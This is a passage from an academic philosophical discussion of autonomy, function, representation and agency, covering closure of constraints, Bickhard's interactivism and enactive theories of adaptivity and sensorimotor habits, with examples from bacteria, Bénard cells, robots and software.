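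Closure explains how a part of a cell can depend on the whole without the whole acting on its parts. An enzyme depends on the entire network, but only particular constraints act on particular processes. Mossio and colleagues argue that a cell's organization consists only of its constraints and excludes the reactions inside it. An enzyme that breaks down sugar therefore acts on something outside the organization, even though the sugar is inside the membrane.

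Sugar inside a cell counts as "outside" the cell's organization because it comes and goes within moments, while the enzyme persists and changes what happens to the sugar. The result also means that theories of autonomy don't have to show that a whole acts on its parts. A reaction can have a right speed because other parts of the cell need its product at a certain rate, which requires only that the parts depend on one another.

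### Selection and determination

Barandiaran still maintains that the organization of the whole is a cause, and he compares it to a sieve. To predict which grains of flour will pass through a sieve, we need to know the size of the holes, not the path of every grain. The structure of the sieve selects among the movements of the grains. He argues that an organism's organization likewise selects among small fluctuations in its parts and surroundings, but that the fluctuations it selects also help to sustain it.

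It is easy to see how the sieve can act on the flour, because they are separate objects. An organism is not separate from its parts in this way. When a membrane selects which molecules enter, one part acts on things that were outside it, as Mossio and colleagues would say. But if the organism as a whole selects the movements of its own parts, Kim's dilemma applies again. Barandiaran himself says that the whole organization is no different from all its constituents and their relationships taken together, and on that reading it has no causal power beyond theirs.

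A cell can keep selecting molecules partly because its selection helps maintain its membrane, whereas sifting can't repair a sieve's torn mesh. If the membrane lets in too little food, the reactions that renew it slow down, and the cell may not survive to select more molecules.

El-Hani and Queiroz propose describing the influence of a whole on its parts as determination rather than causation. They say that causing something means bringing about an event, whereas determining something means making it so that it could not be otherwise, or at least does not tend to be. In *downward determination*, a general principle of organization limits what the parts of a certain kind of system do. For example, a molecule has fewer possible interactions in a cell than it would in a test tube. Because the principle is not an event in the cell, it does not act on the parts at the moment when they produce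 it.

This avoids the circularity but gives up the causal power that many theorists of autonomy wanted, since a general principle cannot start a motor or close a channel. El-Hani and Queiroz could reply that something can be real without having causal powers of its own. But a theory that treats an organism as the source of its actions still has to explain what in the organism produces them.

In their work on closure, the philosopher Alvaro Moreno and his co-authors see no need for a special kind of determination here. They consider a related proposal, that the form of the whole constrains its parts, and argue that constraints acting on the parts' surrounding conditions can replace it without losing explanatory power. This seems right for a cell, since it is hard to see what the cell's form would add to an explanation of how the membrane, enzymes and channels affect their surroundings.

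### Bénard cells

A heated liquid provides a simpler test of these accounts. Suppose that someone puts a thin layer of water between two horizontal plates and warms the lower one. At first, heat passes upward by conduction and the water stays still. The warm water at the bottom is slightly less dense, so it tends to rise, but viscosity slows it and its heat leaks into the water around it. Physicists compare these effects with the *Rayleigh number*:

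Ra = gαΔTd³ / (νκ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α measures how much the liquid expands as it warms, ΔT is the temperature difference between the plates, d is the distance between them, ν is the liquid's viscosity divided by its density, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through it. When Ra exceeds about 1,708, the liquid begins to circulate. In a layer of room-temperature water 5 millimetres deep, this takes a temperature difference of about 1 °C. A layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of that difference.

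Warm water now rises in some places and cool water sinks in others, forming regular *Bénard cells* in which billions of molecules circulate together. Heat escapes faster than it did by conduction. The formula predicts when this circulation starts without tracking individual molecules, so the onset of the pattern is structurally emergent but not weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense. Which way a particular cell turns can depend on tiny disturbances, and predicting it might require simulating them.

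Mossio and colleagues quote the philosopher Alicia Juarrero, who writes that once the cell has captured a molecule, the global structure constrains the molecule's behaviour. They agree that the cell acts on the water around it by drawing it into the circulation. But once a molecule is inside, the forces from its neighbours and from gravity explain its path. Adding the cell as a further cause would count the same forces twice, because the cell consists of those molecules and their interactions.

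For Barandiaran, by contrast, the pattern selects how the molecules move. The two accounts agree on every molecule's path and differ only on whether to call the pattern's role in explaining it causal. An interventionist could side with Barandiaran, since stirring the water to break up the pattern would change where the molecules go.

On any of these accounts, a Bénard cell is not autonomous. It helps to maintain itself by drawing in water that keeps the circulation going, but it has only one constraint, the circulation as a whole. Barandiaran adds that the molecules all contribute in the same way. The cell cannot prevent itself from disappearing when the heat is turned off.

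### Software and transistors

Ellis (2023), in *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, argues that every emergent level has causal powers, in digital computers as well as in living things, and that no level of physics is causally complete. He defines causation as making a difference, and by that standard software exerts downward causation on transistors. If a programmer changes one instruction so that a program sorts names from Z to A instead of from A to Z, many transistors will switch differently, though the chip and the laws of physics are the same.

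The instruction is just a pattern of electric charge in the computer's memory, and the charge causes the computer's behaviour, as a sceptic will point out. But the same objection applies to a bacterium, whose organization is just an arrangement of molecules. The replies to Kim apply to both. In Bedau's terms, much of what a complicated program does is weakly emergent. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can act as a universal computer, which can run any program.

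The stored instructions also meet Mossio and colleagues' definition of a constraint, since they affect where the current goes and stay the same while it flows. They select among the possible states of the transistors as a sieve selects grains. An algorithm can determine what happens in a computer if a general principle of organization can do so in a cell.

Requiring strong emergence might exclude software, but it could also exclude bacteria, since nobody has shown that a bacterium is strongly emergent. Another possible difference is randomness. Ellis holds that random molecular events play an important part in the emergence of agency, whereas engineers design chips to keep such events from changing the result of a computation. But engineers can also connect a device that supplies random numbers from electrical noise, and a program that uses those numbers to choose between two moves in a game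 has no more at stake than it did without them.

Software affects the transistors it runs on, but there is closure of constraints between them only if those effects help to maintain the program. In the main memory of most computers, the charge that stores each bit leaks away in a fraction of a second unless a circuit renews it. The pattern of charge that makes up a running program therefore lasts only while power flows, much as a flame lasts only while it has fuel. But the circuit renews the charge in the same way whether the program is sorting names or stuck in a useless loop, and the program neither made the circuit nor repairs it. So there is ordinarily no closure of constraints between the software and the transistors.

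Downward causation is therefore not enough for autonomy. If it were, any word processor would qualify.

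## Function and meaning in interactivism

In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) rejects Kim's exclusion argument and then builds an account that runs from the persistence of a flame to the ability to think about numbers. He bases his theory of norms on systems that help maintain the conditions they need. A running program is not such a system, because it needs electric power but does nothing to keep the power on.

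### From the flame to the bacterium

An atom lasts because changing it would take more energy than its surroundings normally deliver, so it would survive in isolation, whereas a flame would go out. Some far-from-equilibrium processes depend entirely on external support, such as a reaction in a vat that continues only while pumps supply fresh chemicals.

A candle flame helps keep itself burning. It melts and vaporizes its wax and keeps the wick hot enough for combustion. Its hot gas rises, which carries off waste and draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls such a system *self-maintenant*. But a flame can only burn, so it can't switch to another activity when the wax runs low.

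A bacterium swims in a fairly straight line for a while, then tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. It tends to keep swimming if the sugar concentration has been rising, and tumbles sooner if the concentration has been falling. The bacterium is Bickhard's standard example of recursive self-maintenance because swimming helps to maintain it in the first situation and tumbling helps in the second.

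In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard lists what recursive self-maintenance requires. The system must have a way to tell conditions apart, at least two ways of contributing to its own persistence, and a connection that switches between them. The switching machinery must also change much more slowly than the activities it controls. A cell that did nothing but "burn" sulphur through a complex metabolism would have lasting machinery but no switching. It would rank above the flame and below the bacterium on Bickhard's graded scale of autonomy.

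Vernon and colleagues suggest that self-maintenance and recursive self-maintenance generalize self-production in autopoiesis. These concepts are more general because Bickhard's definition does not require a system to produce its own components or a boundary, which are the most demanding conditions of autopoiesis.

### Serving a function and having one

For Bickhard, a process *serves a function* for a system if it helps keep that system far from equilibrium. Functions are therefore relative to a system. The hooks that hold a tapeworm in the gut serve a function for the worm but not for its host.

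This definition covers only success. A kidney that has stopped filtering blood serves no function, yet it has failed at something. To explain failure, Bickhard says that one process *presupposes* another if it can do its job only when the other does too. The heart, muscles and brain can go on working only if something in the kidneys' position filters the blood. The kidney therefore *has* the function of filtering, and a kidney that does not filter is dysfunctional. If a dialysis machine takes over, the machine serves the function, but the kidney still has it.

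The same distinction helps with accidental contributions. Suppose a doctor hears an odd heartbeat, finds a disease and saves the patient. The sound of the heart contributed to the patient's survival, but few people would say that making noise is a function of the heart. Bickhard mentions such cases as a challenge to his model and discusses them elsewhere. One possible reply is that the sound served a function on that occasion, but the heart does not have that function, because no other part of the body depends on the sound.

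It is harder to settle whether any of this amounts to a norm. Many philosophers agree with David Hume that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. On the usual reconstruction of his argument, a new term can enter only through a definition that uses terms already in the premises. Replacing the new term with its definition leaves only those earlier terms, so purely factual premises yield purely factual conclusions. Bickhard replies that some definitions do not allow this replacement. For example, David Hilbert's axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" by how points and lines relate to each other, and they supply no phrase that could replace either word.

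The reply removes one argument against deriving norms from facts but, as Bickhard acknowledges, does not show how to derive them. In his own derivation, he claims only that some processes are useful relative to a flame's stability, not that this stability is a norm. But in that sense damp is useful relative to rust. Bickhard can answer that rust, once formed, needs nothing to last, whereas a flame ends unless something keeps supplying what it needs. This is a real physical difference, so an observer does not choose the standard, but it does not explain why ending would be bad for the flame.

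### Indications that can be false

Some of the conditions a process presupposes lie outside the organism. Swimming up a gradient helps a bacterium only if there is food further up. Its continued swimming presupposes that there is, and this presupposition may be false. Bickhard proposes that such a presupposition is the simplest kind of representation. Its *content*, or what it represents about the world, is the set of conditions under which the activity would work.

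His more complex example, in *Interactivism*, is a frog that faces two flies, a worm and the shadow of a hawk. It could flick its tongue in any of three directions or jump into the water. To choose, the frog needs internal states that indicate which interactions are currently possible. An indication that it can flick its tongue to the left and eat is true if the flick would end in eating, and false if a pane of glass is in the way.

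Bickhard separates this content from *contact*, the effect of the surroundings on the frog's senses. If light from a fly puts the frog's visual system into state A and light from a worm puts it into state B, state A only distinguishes the situations that produce A from those that produce B, and does not represent a fly. The frog represents something when A leads it to indicate that a certain tongue flick will get it a meal. If an experimenter tosses it a food pellet that also produces A, and the frog eats it, the frog has made no mistake, because it never represented the pellet as a fly.

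The content is also *implicit*, because nothing in the frog lists the conditions for a successful flick. These conditions are endless and include an uninjured tongue, clear air, and a fly that stays put for another moment. A failed flick therefore shows that some condition did not hold, but not which one.

In *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, Fulda argues that people who attribute cognition to bacteria assume that pursuing a goal requires representing the goal and the means to it, and he doubts that it does. Bickhard's account does not give the bacterium anything as elaborate as a desire for sugar and a belief about how to get it. But Fulda's doubt still has some force, because one could say that swimming works in some places and not in others without calling anything true or false. Bickhard therefore needs a reason to treat a failed activity as an error.

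### A bacterium in saccharin

Bickhard's reason is that some systems can detect their own failures. In *Interaction and Representation*, he assesses theories by whether they allow a representation to be wrong and, as a harder test, whether they allow the system itself to sometimes discover the error. Animals learn from their mistakes, which they could not do if only an outside observer could detect them.

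An old sceptical argument concludes that nobody can check whether their own representations are true, because they would have to compare them with the world, and their only access to the world is through more representations. Bickhard's solution is to make both sides of the comparison internal. An organism that begins an interaction is prepared for its internal states to develop within a certain range. If they develop differently, the organism can register the difference without independent access to the world.

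Closure alone could not show that the bacterium following an indigestible chemical is in error. Suppose the chemical is saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and that it affects the bacterium's receptor just as sugar does. The bacterium keeps swimming as the concentration rises. On the interactivist account, its activity presupposes that food lies ahead, and that presupposition is false.

Whether the bacterium can *detect* the error depends on how its machinery works. If the receptor alone controls tumbling, the bacterium's internal processes run just as they would with sugar until its energy runs out. It then starves because of the error without having detected it.

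Suppose that a falling energy supply also triggers tumbling. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has a receptor that responds to changes in the cell's energy metabolism. A bacterium that tumbled when its energy fell would eventually turn away from the saccharin. But it would also tumble if its energy fell because oxygen was scarce, so the tumble is a response to low energy and not clearly a response to an error about food.

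A better case would be a bacterium whose receptor lost influence over tumbling whenever a strong signal from it brought no rise in energy. This bacterium would stop following saccharin because of the mismatch between what usually follows the signal and what followed it this time.

Bickhard describes failure in two ways that lead to different conclusions here. He says that an activity is false if it does not contribute to maintaining the system, and that an anticipation is false if the interaction does not go as the system is prepared for it to go. All three bacteria are in error by the first standard, but the one that the receptor alone controls is not in error by the second, because nothing happened that it was unprepared for. So the ordinary bacterium is a good example of recursive self-maintenance, but a doubtful example of error that the system can detect.

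It is also easy to build a machine that detects a mismatch. The controller of a gas boiler opens the valve, makes a spark and waits for a signal from a flame sensor. If no signal comes within a few seconds, it shuts the valve. The controller has compared what should have happened with what did and changed its behaviour as a result. For Bickhard, this is still not an error *for the boiler*, since lighting the gas serves the people in the house and does not help the boiler to persist. He says that the notion of an indication is itself normative and that its normativity has to come from functions in a far-from-equilibrium system, so any problem left unsettled in the theory of function is also a problem for the theory of representation.

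### The argument against encoding

Many theories hold that a state represents something by corresponding to it, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to the temperature. Bickhard calls the view that all representation works by such a code *encodingism*. He accepts that codes exist and are useful, but argues that their content always comes from somewhere else.

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only for people who already know the dots, the letter and the rule that links them. Telegraph operators can use the code to send the letter down a wire, but nobody could learn from it what an S is.

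A natural correspondence, like a conventional one, is informative only to someone who already knows what corresponds to what. Detectors deep in a mine count neutrinos, particles that nuclear fusion in the sun produces, so the count carries information about the sun. But physicists can use the count to learn about the sun only because they already know about neutrinos, fusion and how the two are related. They could not discover from the count alone that it corresponds to anything. According to Bickhard, the same is true of activity in the optic nerve.

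Natural correspondences are also too plentiful. When someone looks at a table, her brain activity is causally connected to the table, but also to the light reaching her eyes, the table a moment earlier, the tree that supplied the wood and the sun under which the tree grew. Something has to determine that she sees the table and not the tree. If an interpreter inside her head selects the right connection, it must already represent tables and trees, and the same question arises about how it does so.

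Bickhard concludes that the most basic representations must have their content built in. He compares this to the arc of a circle, which could not be that arc without its relation to the circle's centre. A glass on a table, by contrast, remains the same glass when someone lifts it off. Like the arc, a readiness to flick and eat could not be that readiness without depending on the conditions under which flicking leads to eating.

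The argument works well against codes that depend on a designer, but it is less decisive against theories that give correspondence a role in learning. The philosopher Fred Dretske holds that a state comes to control a behaviour because of what the state correlates with. Bickhard objects that an organism has no access to the correlation, so the correlation cannot affect the organism. But when a dog hears a bell before every meal, each pairing leaves a trace in its brain. The correlation comes to affect the dog's behaviour through those traces, so the dog does not have to inspect the correlation.

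### Two robots

On Bickhard's view, the 1s and 0s in a warehouse robot's map mean something to the engineer who chose them but nothing to the robot. The map divides the floor into squares, with 1 for "blocked" and 0 for "clear". If the engineer reversed the two symbols and adjusted the program to match, the robot would drive exactly as before. If a worker moves a shelf, the staff would consider the map wrong, but the stored numbers do not conflict with anything in the robot.

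Bickhard makes a similar point about a toy car described by the philosopher Robert Cummins. A card slides through the car, and a peg that follows a groove in the card turns the front wheels. If the groove has the same shape as the route through a maze, the car gets through, and Cummins says that the groove represents the route. Bickhard answers that the groove is right only if the car is meant to get through the maze. If the aim were to hit a particular wall, the same card would be wrong, and nothing in the car settles which aim is right.

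A second robot starts without a map. It records which sensor readings follow each of its movements, and after some weeks it learns that when its sensors are in state A, driving forward leads to state C. People would say that A occurs in front of a certain door, but the robot can use A even though no one has assigned it that meaning. One day the door is shut and the robot bumps into it. Its sensors don't enter state C as expected, so the robot revises its record.

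The second robot comes much closer to what Bickhard asks for. *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents* argues that informational correspondence is the wrong basis for building machines with genuine representations, which leaves open the possibility that another basis might succeed. Bickhard describes the evolution of representation as a natural part of the evolution of agents, including robots.

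The two robots differ less in what they store than in how they use it. Many robots with maps use them to predict what their sensors should register next, and correct the map when the prediction fails. A map used this way does the same job as the learned record, even if an engineer chose the symbols. The second robot also has the same problem as the boiler. Its prediction fails when it hits the door, but it does not depend on its predictions to stay in existence. Critics of existing robots emphasize this.

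### Organisms without a history

The main rival to Bickhard's theory of function is the *etiological* theory, which defines a thing's function by its causal history. On the evolutionary version, which Ruth Millikan developed, kidneys have the function of filtering blood because natural selection favoured ancestors whose kidneys filtered blood. Teleosemantics explains representation in terms of such functions. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, says that all representations have truth conditions, meaning that they divide the possibilities into those that would make them true and those that would not. A teleosemantic theory has to explain a state's truth conditions by what the state is for.

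Millikan imagines a lion that comes into existence by chance and matches a lion in the zoo molecule for molecule. The evolutionary theory of function implies that the new lion's heart has no function, because the heart has no ancestors. On Bickhard's account, the heart has a function as soon as the rest of the lion depends on it. Philosophers often discuss the same puzzle using Swampman, a chance duplicate of a human being.

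Defenders of the evolutionary theory can accept the odd result. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* reports their reply that they are making empirical claims, not analysing everyday concepts, so intuitions about an imaginary creature count for little. Bickhard agrees that a theory can be counterintuitive and still be right. His main objection is that functions of this kind make no difference to anything an organism does, since the two lions behave identically even though, on that theory, only one has organs with functions.

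History adds nothing to a lion's present powers, but that may not matter. A perfect forgery will buy the same groceries as a genuine banknote, but the difference between them is real and can explain, for example, why one of them exists. The evolutionary theory explains why lions have hearts, while Bickhard's explains what a heart contributes now. The two theories conflict only if each is meant to give the one correct meaning of "function".

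Bickhard adds that the evolutionary theory is circular. The first kidneys must have been useful before selection could favour them, and he says that usefulness is already normative. An evolutionary theorist can deny that it is normative, because selection requires only that animals with kidneys leave more offspring, which is a causal fact. If usefulness for reproduction is merely causal, it is hard to see why usefulness for persistence would be normative.

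Each theory explains some cases better than the other. Pacific salmon die after spawning. Spawning has an obvious function on the evolutionary theory, but it does not help the individual salmon persist, so Bickhard would have to say that it maintains a larger system, such as the population. His theory handles learning better. A frog that spits out a pebble and becomes more selective can register that flicking its tongue did not get it a meal, but it cannot consult its evolutionary history to find out what its visual states are supposed to represent. A defender of Millikan could accept this and say that the bad taste guides the learning, while evolutionary history determines what the frog was wrong about. Animals' ability to detect errors shows that they have signals of failure, but not that those signals determine what their states mean.

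### Functions for flames and storms

Bickhard's definition of function is broad. It implies that drawing in oxygen serves a function for a flame, and that a hurricane's winds serve a function for the storm because they speed up the evaporation that sustains it. Villalobos and Ward observe that nobody thinks a flame consumes wax because it seeks to keep existing.

Bickhard can agree with them about seeking. A flame has no alternatives to select among, so it has neither goals nor representations, although it does have processes that help sustain it. His notion of *having* a function may also apply more widely than he would like. In a hurricane, air flows inward near the sea because air at the centre is rising, and the air at the centre keeps rising because moist air flows in. Each process presupposes the other, so by his definition the rising air has the function of drawing in more. He reserves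 the term *proper function* for what an organism's metabolism or embryonic development presupposes. This excludes storms, but only because the definition mentions biology.

Moss (2024), in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency*, asks whether norms begin with the living cell or whether a consistent naturalist must also look for their seeds in non-living matter. Bickhard's theory fits the second option because it places the seeds in the flame, with the capacity for error coming later. People who find it absurd that a storm could dysfunction will see this as a reason to reject the theory. The claim is less absurd if "function" at this level means only "contribution", but then function is no longer normative at this level, and normativity has to arise somewhere between the flame and the bacterium.

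Active materials are test cases for recursive self-maintenance. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses these non-living things, which propel themselves and can sometimes follow gradients and avoid obstacles. A droplet that moved toward the chemical that fuels it would look much like a bacterium looking for sugar, but a flame creeping along a fuse also moves toward fresh fuel. For Bickhard, the question is whether the droplet has two ways of keeping itself going and separate machinery that switches between them, or only one process that runs faster where there is more fuel.

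### Being useful and being true

Even if representation exists to keep an organism going, a representation can help the organism without being true. Such mistakes are common. For example, a frog might mistake a pebble for food and lunge at it, and the lunge might carry the frog out of reach of a snake.

An interactivist can reply that the frog's state indicated a meal and no meal followed, so the indication was false even though the outcome was lucky. An indication can also be true and harmful, as when the frog's tongue catches a poisonous fly. Survival explains why organisms have indications at all, but whether a particular indication is true depends on whether the interaction goes as indicated. This reply relies on the second of Bickhard's two standards of failure. The first is whether the activity contributes to the frog's persistence, and by that standard the indication behind the lucky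 lunge would count as true.

The same approach applies to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of error, in which someone takes a horse for a cow on a dark night. A reader commenting on *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, a post about interpreting the internal states of AI models, suggests using a person's predictions to judge whether they have correctly identified a horse "by their own lights". Someone who expects the animal to moo has made a mistake she can discover for herself.

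Mistakes that never lead to a failed prediction are a harder problem. For centuries, sailors navigated by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. The method works whether or not anyone knows what stars are. If the content of the sailors' belief was only that steering this way would get them home, the belief was true. To count it as false, Bickhard has to include other interactions in its content, such as measuring how nearby stars shift as the earth moves around the sun. That seems right for the stars, but it commits him to saying that two theories have the same content if they predict the same outcome for every possible interaction. Many philosophers think two such theories could still describe the world differently.

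### Blocks, numbers and chess

Much of what people think about has nothing to do with staying alive. Bickhard responds by showing how richer representations could develop from simple indications. Indications can branch, as the frog's do, and they can form chains, as when opening a refrigerator makes it possible to get a drink. In a complex animal, they form a large web.

In this web, a child's representation of a toy block is a group of interactions with two special features. First, the child can get from any interaction with the block to any other, for instance by turning it over to see the back. Second, the whole group survives most other changes. If the block goes into the toy box, the child can recover all the interactions by opening the box, although burning the block would destroy them. Bickhard takes this account of objects from Piaget.

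Numbers are harder to explain because a system can't handle them as it handles physical objects. Bickhard imagines a system that tries an action three times before it gives up. Its activity is an instance of three, but it cannot represent that fact about itself. A second system that interacted with the first as the first interacts with the world could detect and anticipate this pattern. Further levels could represent features of the levels below them. Bickhard presents this only as a sketch of how thought about numbers might be possible. It does not yet explain why 7 + 5 has to be 12, as opposed to why someone expects to get 12 by counting.

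It also does not show where the norm comes from when survival is not involved. A chess player sacrifices her queen because she expects to force checkmate in three moves, and her opponent finds a way out. She can see that she was wrong, though nothing in her body is at risk. An interactivist can say that her expectation was false because the game did not go as she anticipated. But a chess program also anticipates its opponent's replies and revises its plan when the opponent does something else. If a failed anticipation is enough for error in the player, it should be enough in the program. Bickhard can respond that the player's anticipations belong to a system that would cease to exist without its own activity, and that the program's do not. He would then have to explain what her metabolism has to do with her mistake about the queen.

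## Autonomy, agency and sense-making in enactive theory

Enactive theorists can explain the chess player's mistake either by tracing all her norms to her metabolism or by saying that her habits of play sustain one another and have norms of their own. The second explanation came later and matters more for machines, but it has the same structure as the first. Both build on autopoiesis, the self-production of a living cell, and on operational closure, the mutual dependence of a system's processes. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call the later developments extensions of the theory of autopoiesis, and perhaps departures from it.

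### Degrees of better and worse

In 2002, Varela and the biologist Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis gives living things purposes of their own. An autopoietic system keeps producing itself, so whatever helps it continue is good for it. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, replied that autopoiesis alone is not enough for this. A system either produces itself or it does not, so autopoiesis can at most separate events that destroy the system from events that it survives, and cannot explain why hunger is worse than a full stomach for an organism that survives both.

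Suppose a cell stores 10 units of energy, uses 1 unit a minute and dies when the store is empty. With 2 units left, it is just as autopoietic as it was with 8. An observer can see that it is closer to death, but if nothing in the cell responds to the difference, it will carry on unchanged until the tenth minute.

Di Paolo's solution is *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limits of its viability from changes that take it further away, and it acts to reverse the dangerous ones before it reaches a limit. If the cell starts to swim when its energy store falls to 4 units, and finds enough sugar to take in 3 units a minute, the store will rise by 2 units a minute. The cell now treats falling energy as worse than rising energy. Toughness alone is not adaptivity. A thick wall may let a cell survive in very salty water,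 but the wall does the same thing at every salt concentration.

In enactive theory, an adaptive system engages in *sense-making* when it treats its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation, by approaching some things and avoiding others. It does not need an inner description of its surroundings to do this.

Di Paolo's definition does not require a system to detect every danger, so he can say that something is bad for an organism even when the organism doesn't detect it. For example, carbon monoxide stops a sleeper's blood from carrying enough oxygen, and her body may give no warning that wakes her. The gas is still bad for her by his definition, because she is an adaptive system that regulates her temperature and blood sugar, and the gas brings her closer to a limit. A cell that regulates nothing is a harder case for his account. Di Paolo has to say that having 2 units is no worse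 for that cell than having 8, although with 2 it is only two minutes from death.

Adaptivity resembles Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance but requires more. The bacterium whose tumbling is controlled only by its sugar receptor starves in saccharin, but it still meets Bickhard's definition. On a strict reading of Di Paolo, it is not adaptive, because nothing in it registers that it is approaching a limit. *Escherichia coli* is a better example of adaptivity because it also responds to its own energy level.

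### Precariousness and needful freedom

A closed loop of dependence can exist with nothing at stake. For example, two programs on a server might each restart the other after a crash. Each depends on the other for recovery, but if someone deletes one, the other will keep running.

Enactive theorists therefore require *precariousness* as well as closure, meaning that each process in the network would stop without the support of the rest, even if conditions outside stayed the same. Enzymes break down, for example, so a cell that stops making new ones will soon have none. A wineglass is fragile but not precarious, because it will last for centuries if nobody knocks it over.

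Some bacteria survive drought by forming spores, which have almost no metabolism and can last for years in dry soil. A spore persists in much the same way as a stone, so an enactivist has to say either that the bacterium has suspended its autonomy or that the ability to resume metabolism is enough for autonomy.

The link between precariousness and purpose comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote about metabolism in the 1960s. An organism is free of its matter in one respect, because it remains the same individual while its molecules come and go. But it cannot stop exchanging them, so this freedom is also a need. Barandiaran uses Jonas's phrase "needful freedom" for this. He adds that freedom and need grow together, so that as organisms become capable of more, from animal movement to human imagination, the distance between a need and its satisfaction increases and they depend on more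 specific conditions.

Some facts about nutrition fit this picture. *E. coli* can live on sugar and a few salts, whereas humans need nine amino acids and thirteen vitamins from food. But greater dependence does not always come with greater freedom. A tapeworm relies on its host for nutrients that many free-living animals make themselves, and it does far less than they do.

### A protocell

Barandiaran explains how norms arise with a *protocell*, a simple precursor of a living cell. It contains three kinds of molecule, A, B and C, inside a membrane made of molecules of a fourth kind, M. Food, F, comes in through the membrane and waste, W, goes out. There are three reactions:

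- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

Suppose that one molecule of A goes through the whole cycle. It splits into B and a molecule of waste. B then splits into C and a membrane molecule, and C combines with a molecule of food to make two molecules of A. B and C have both appeared and disappeared, so the overall change is:

A + F → 2A + W + M

On net, each turn converts one molecule of food into a new A, a molecule of waste and a membrane molecule (F → A + W + M). If every A goes through the cycle at each turn, the number of A's doubles. After ten turns, one A has become 1,024, and the cell has used 1,023 molecules of food and made 1,023 membrane molecules.

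If a spherical cell doubles in volume, the area of its membrane must grow by a factor of at least 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, or the swelling contents will burst it. If the membrane's area also doubles, there is exactly enough for two spheres of the original size, so the cell could divide.

Even a cell that is not growing needs new membrane, because M molecules decay. Suppose the membrane consists of 10,000 molecules and loses 1% of them each minute. B must then supply 100 new ones a minute to maintain it. If B supplies only 80, the number will fall toward 8,000, where losses would again match production. But if the membrane tears at 9,000, A, B and C will drift apart, C will seldom meet any food, and the cycle will run down until it produces no M at all.

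The other rates also have limits. Barandiaran points out that the membrane must let food in slowly enough to keep the cell from bursting, but fast enough to keep the cycle going. Each process *presupposes* that the others run at suitable rates, much as Bickhard's heart presupposes a working kidney. For Barandiaran, the norms come from these presuppositions. B functions properly when its concentration and reaction rate are what the rest of the network needs, and no law of nature guarantees that they will be.

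The size of the membrane and how fast it decays determine the required rate of 100 molecules a minute, regardless of anyone's wishes. The same is true of how often an iron bridge must be painted to keep it from rusting through, yet few philosophers would conclude that the bridge has norms of its own. The protocell differs because the reaction that makes M depends on the membrane it helps to maintain, whereas the painters would still exist if the bridge fell down. This explains why the standard belongs to the protocell and not to somebody else, but, as with the flame, it does not explain why continuing is good.

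So far the protocell has fixed reaction rates, so it either meets its standards or falls apart. To be adaptive, it must adjust what it does. Barandiaran's minimal candidate is a membrane that controls the intake of food and the output of waste. For example, its pores might open wider as pressure rises. This differs from the safety valve on a pressure cooker, which also opens before the vessel bursts, because the valve and the cooker do not make each other. Barandiaran thinks movement is a clearer case. When a complex metabolic system propels itself toward nutrients, he says it is acting, because it needs to eat.

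### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned this line of thought into a general definition. It requires an agent to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, to be the source of some of its interactions with them (*interactional asymmetry*) and to regulate those interactions according to norms. An agent is then an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Barandiaran and Almendros later used these requirements to argue that large language models are not agents.

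Five cases show what each condition rules out.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Weak | Weak | No |
| Tremor | Yes, the person | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | No | Partial | Assigned only |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sedated patient on a ventilator | Yes | Very little | Norms, but little regulation of exchanges |

People can identify a tornado and track it across a map, even though it has no sharp boundary. It can also destroy a town, which the same air could not do on a calm day. But it does not adjust its exchanges with the surrounding air to keep itself going, so it does not meet the condition of normativity.

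A Parkinson's tremor fails only the third condition, for the same reason as an epileptic seizure. Shivering can look similar, but it starts when the body cools and stops when the body warms up.

The observer decides what counts as part of the thermostat. One engineer might include only the box on the wall, while another includes the boiler. The thermostat regulates something, but its goal is assigned to it.

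A bacterium meets all three conditions because it makes its own membrane, powers its own motor and steers toward the sugar it needs. Asymmetry probably doesn't require the agent to supply the energy. A gliding gull gets much of the energy for its flight from moving air, but it controls its course by adjusting its wings.

A deeply sedated patient in intensive care is harder to classify. A ventilator moves air in and out of her lungs at a rate a doctor has set, and a pump delivers food through a tube. Her cells still rebuild themselves, and an infection would still be bad for her, so she remains an individual with norms. But she no longer controls most of her exchanges with her surroundings, so by the 2009 definition she has very little agency at this level, although her kidneys and immune system still regulate her body.

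Life support does not by itself remove a patient's agency. Some ventilators let the patient begin a breath and then help her complete it, so she partly controls the rate. A patient who is awake and answers questions by blinking is plainly an agent, even if a machine does all her breathing. She does not have to maintain herself unaided to be an agent, since every organism relies on things it did not make. The three conditions therefore distinguish having norms from acting on them, although the bacterium does both.

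### Habits that sustain themselves

A patient who answers by blinking follows norms of conversation that are hard to derive from her metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues did not restrict agency to living organisms, and some enactive theorists have looked for self-maintenance in behaviour itself.

Their basic unit is the habit. People walk on a path across a field because it is clear, and their walking keeps it clear. A habit sustains itself in a similar way. Each time a person exercises it, changes in her brain and body make it easier to exercise again, while a neglected habit weakens. A single habit, like a candle flame, keeps itself going without depending on other parts with different jobs.

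A network of habits can resemble a cell more closely. Suppose the chess player likes an opening that leads to sharp attacks. Playing it keeps her in practice at calculating long sequences of moves, and if she calculated less well, she would start to lose games with it. The two habits depend on each other, and both would fade without exercise.

*Sensorimotor autonomy* is autonomy at the level of perception and action. A person's network of habits has closure and is precarious, and it can be adaptive if she changes how she acts when part of it is in danger. Thompson, whom Villalobos and Ward quote, describes a "sensorimotor self" that arises at this level, in addition to the bodily self that metabolism produces.

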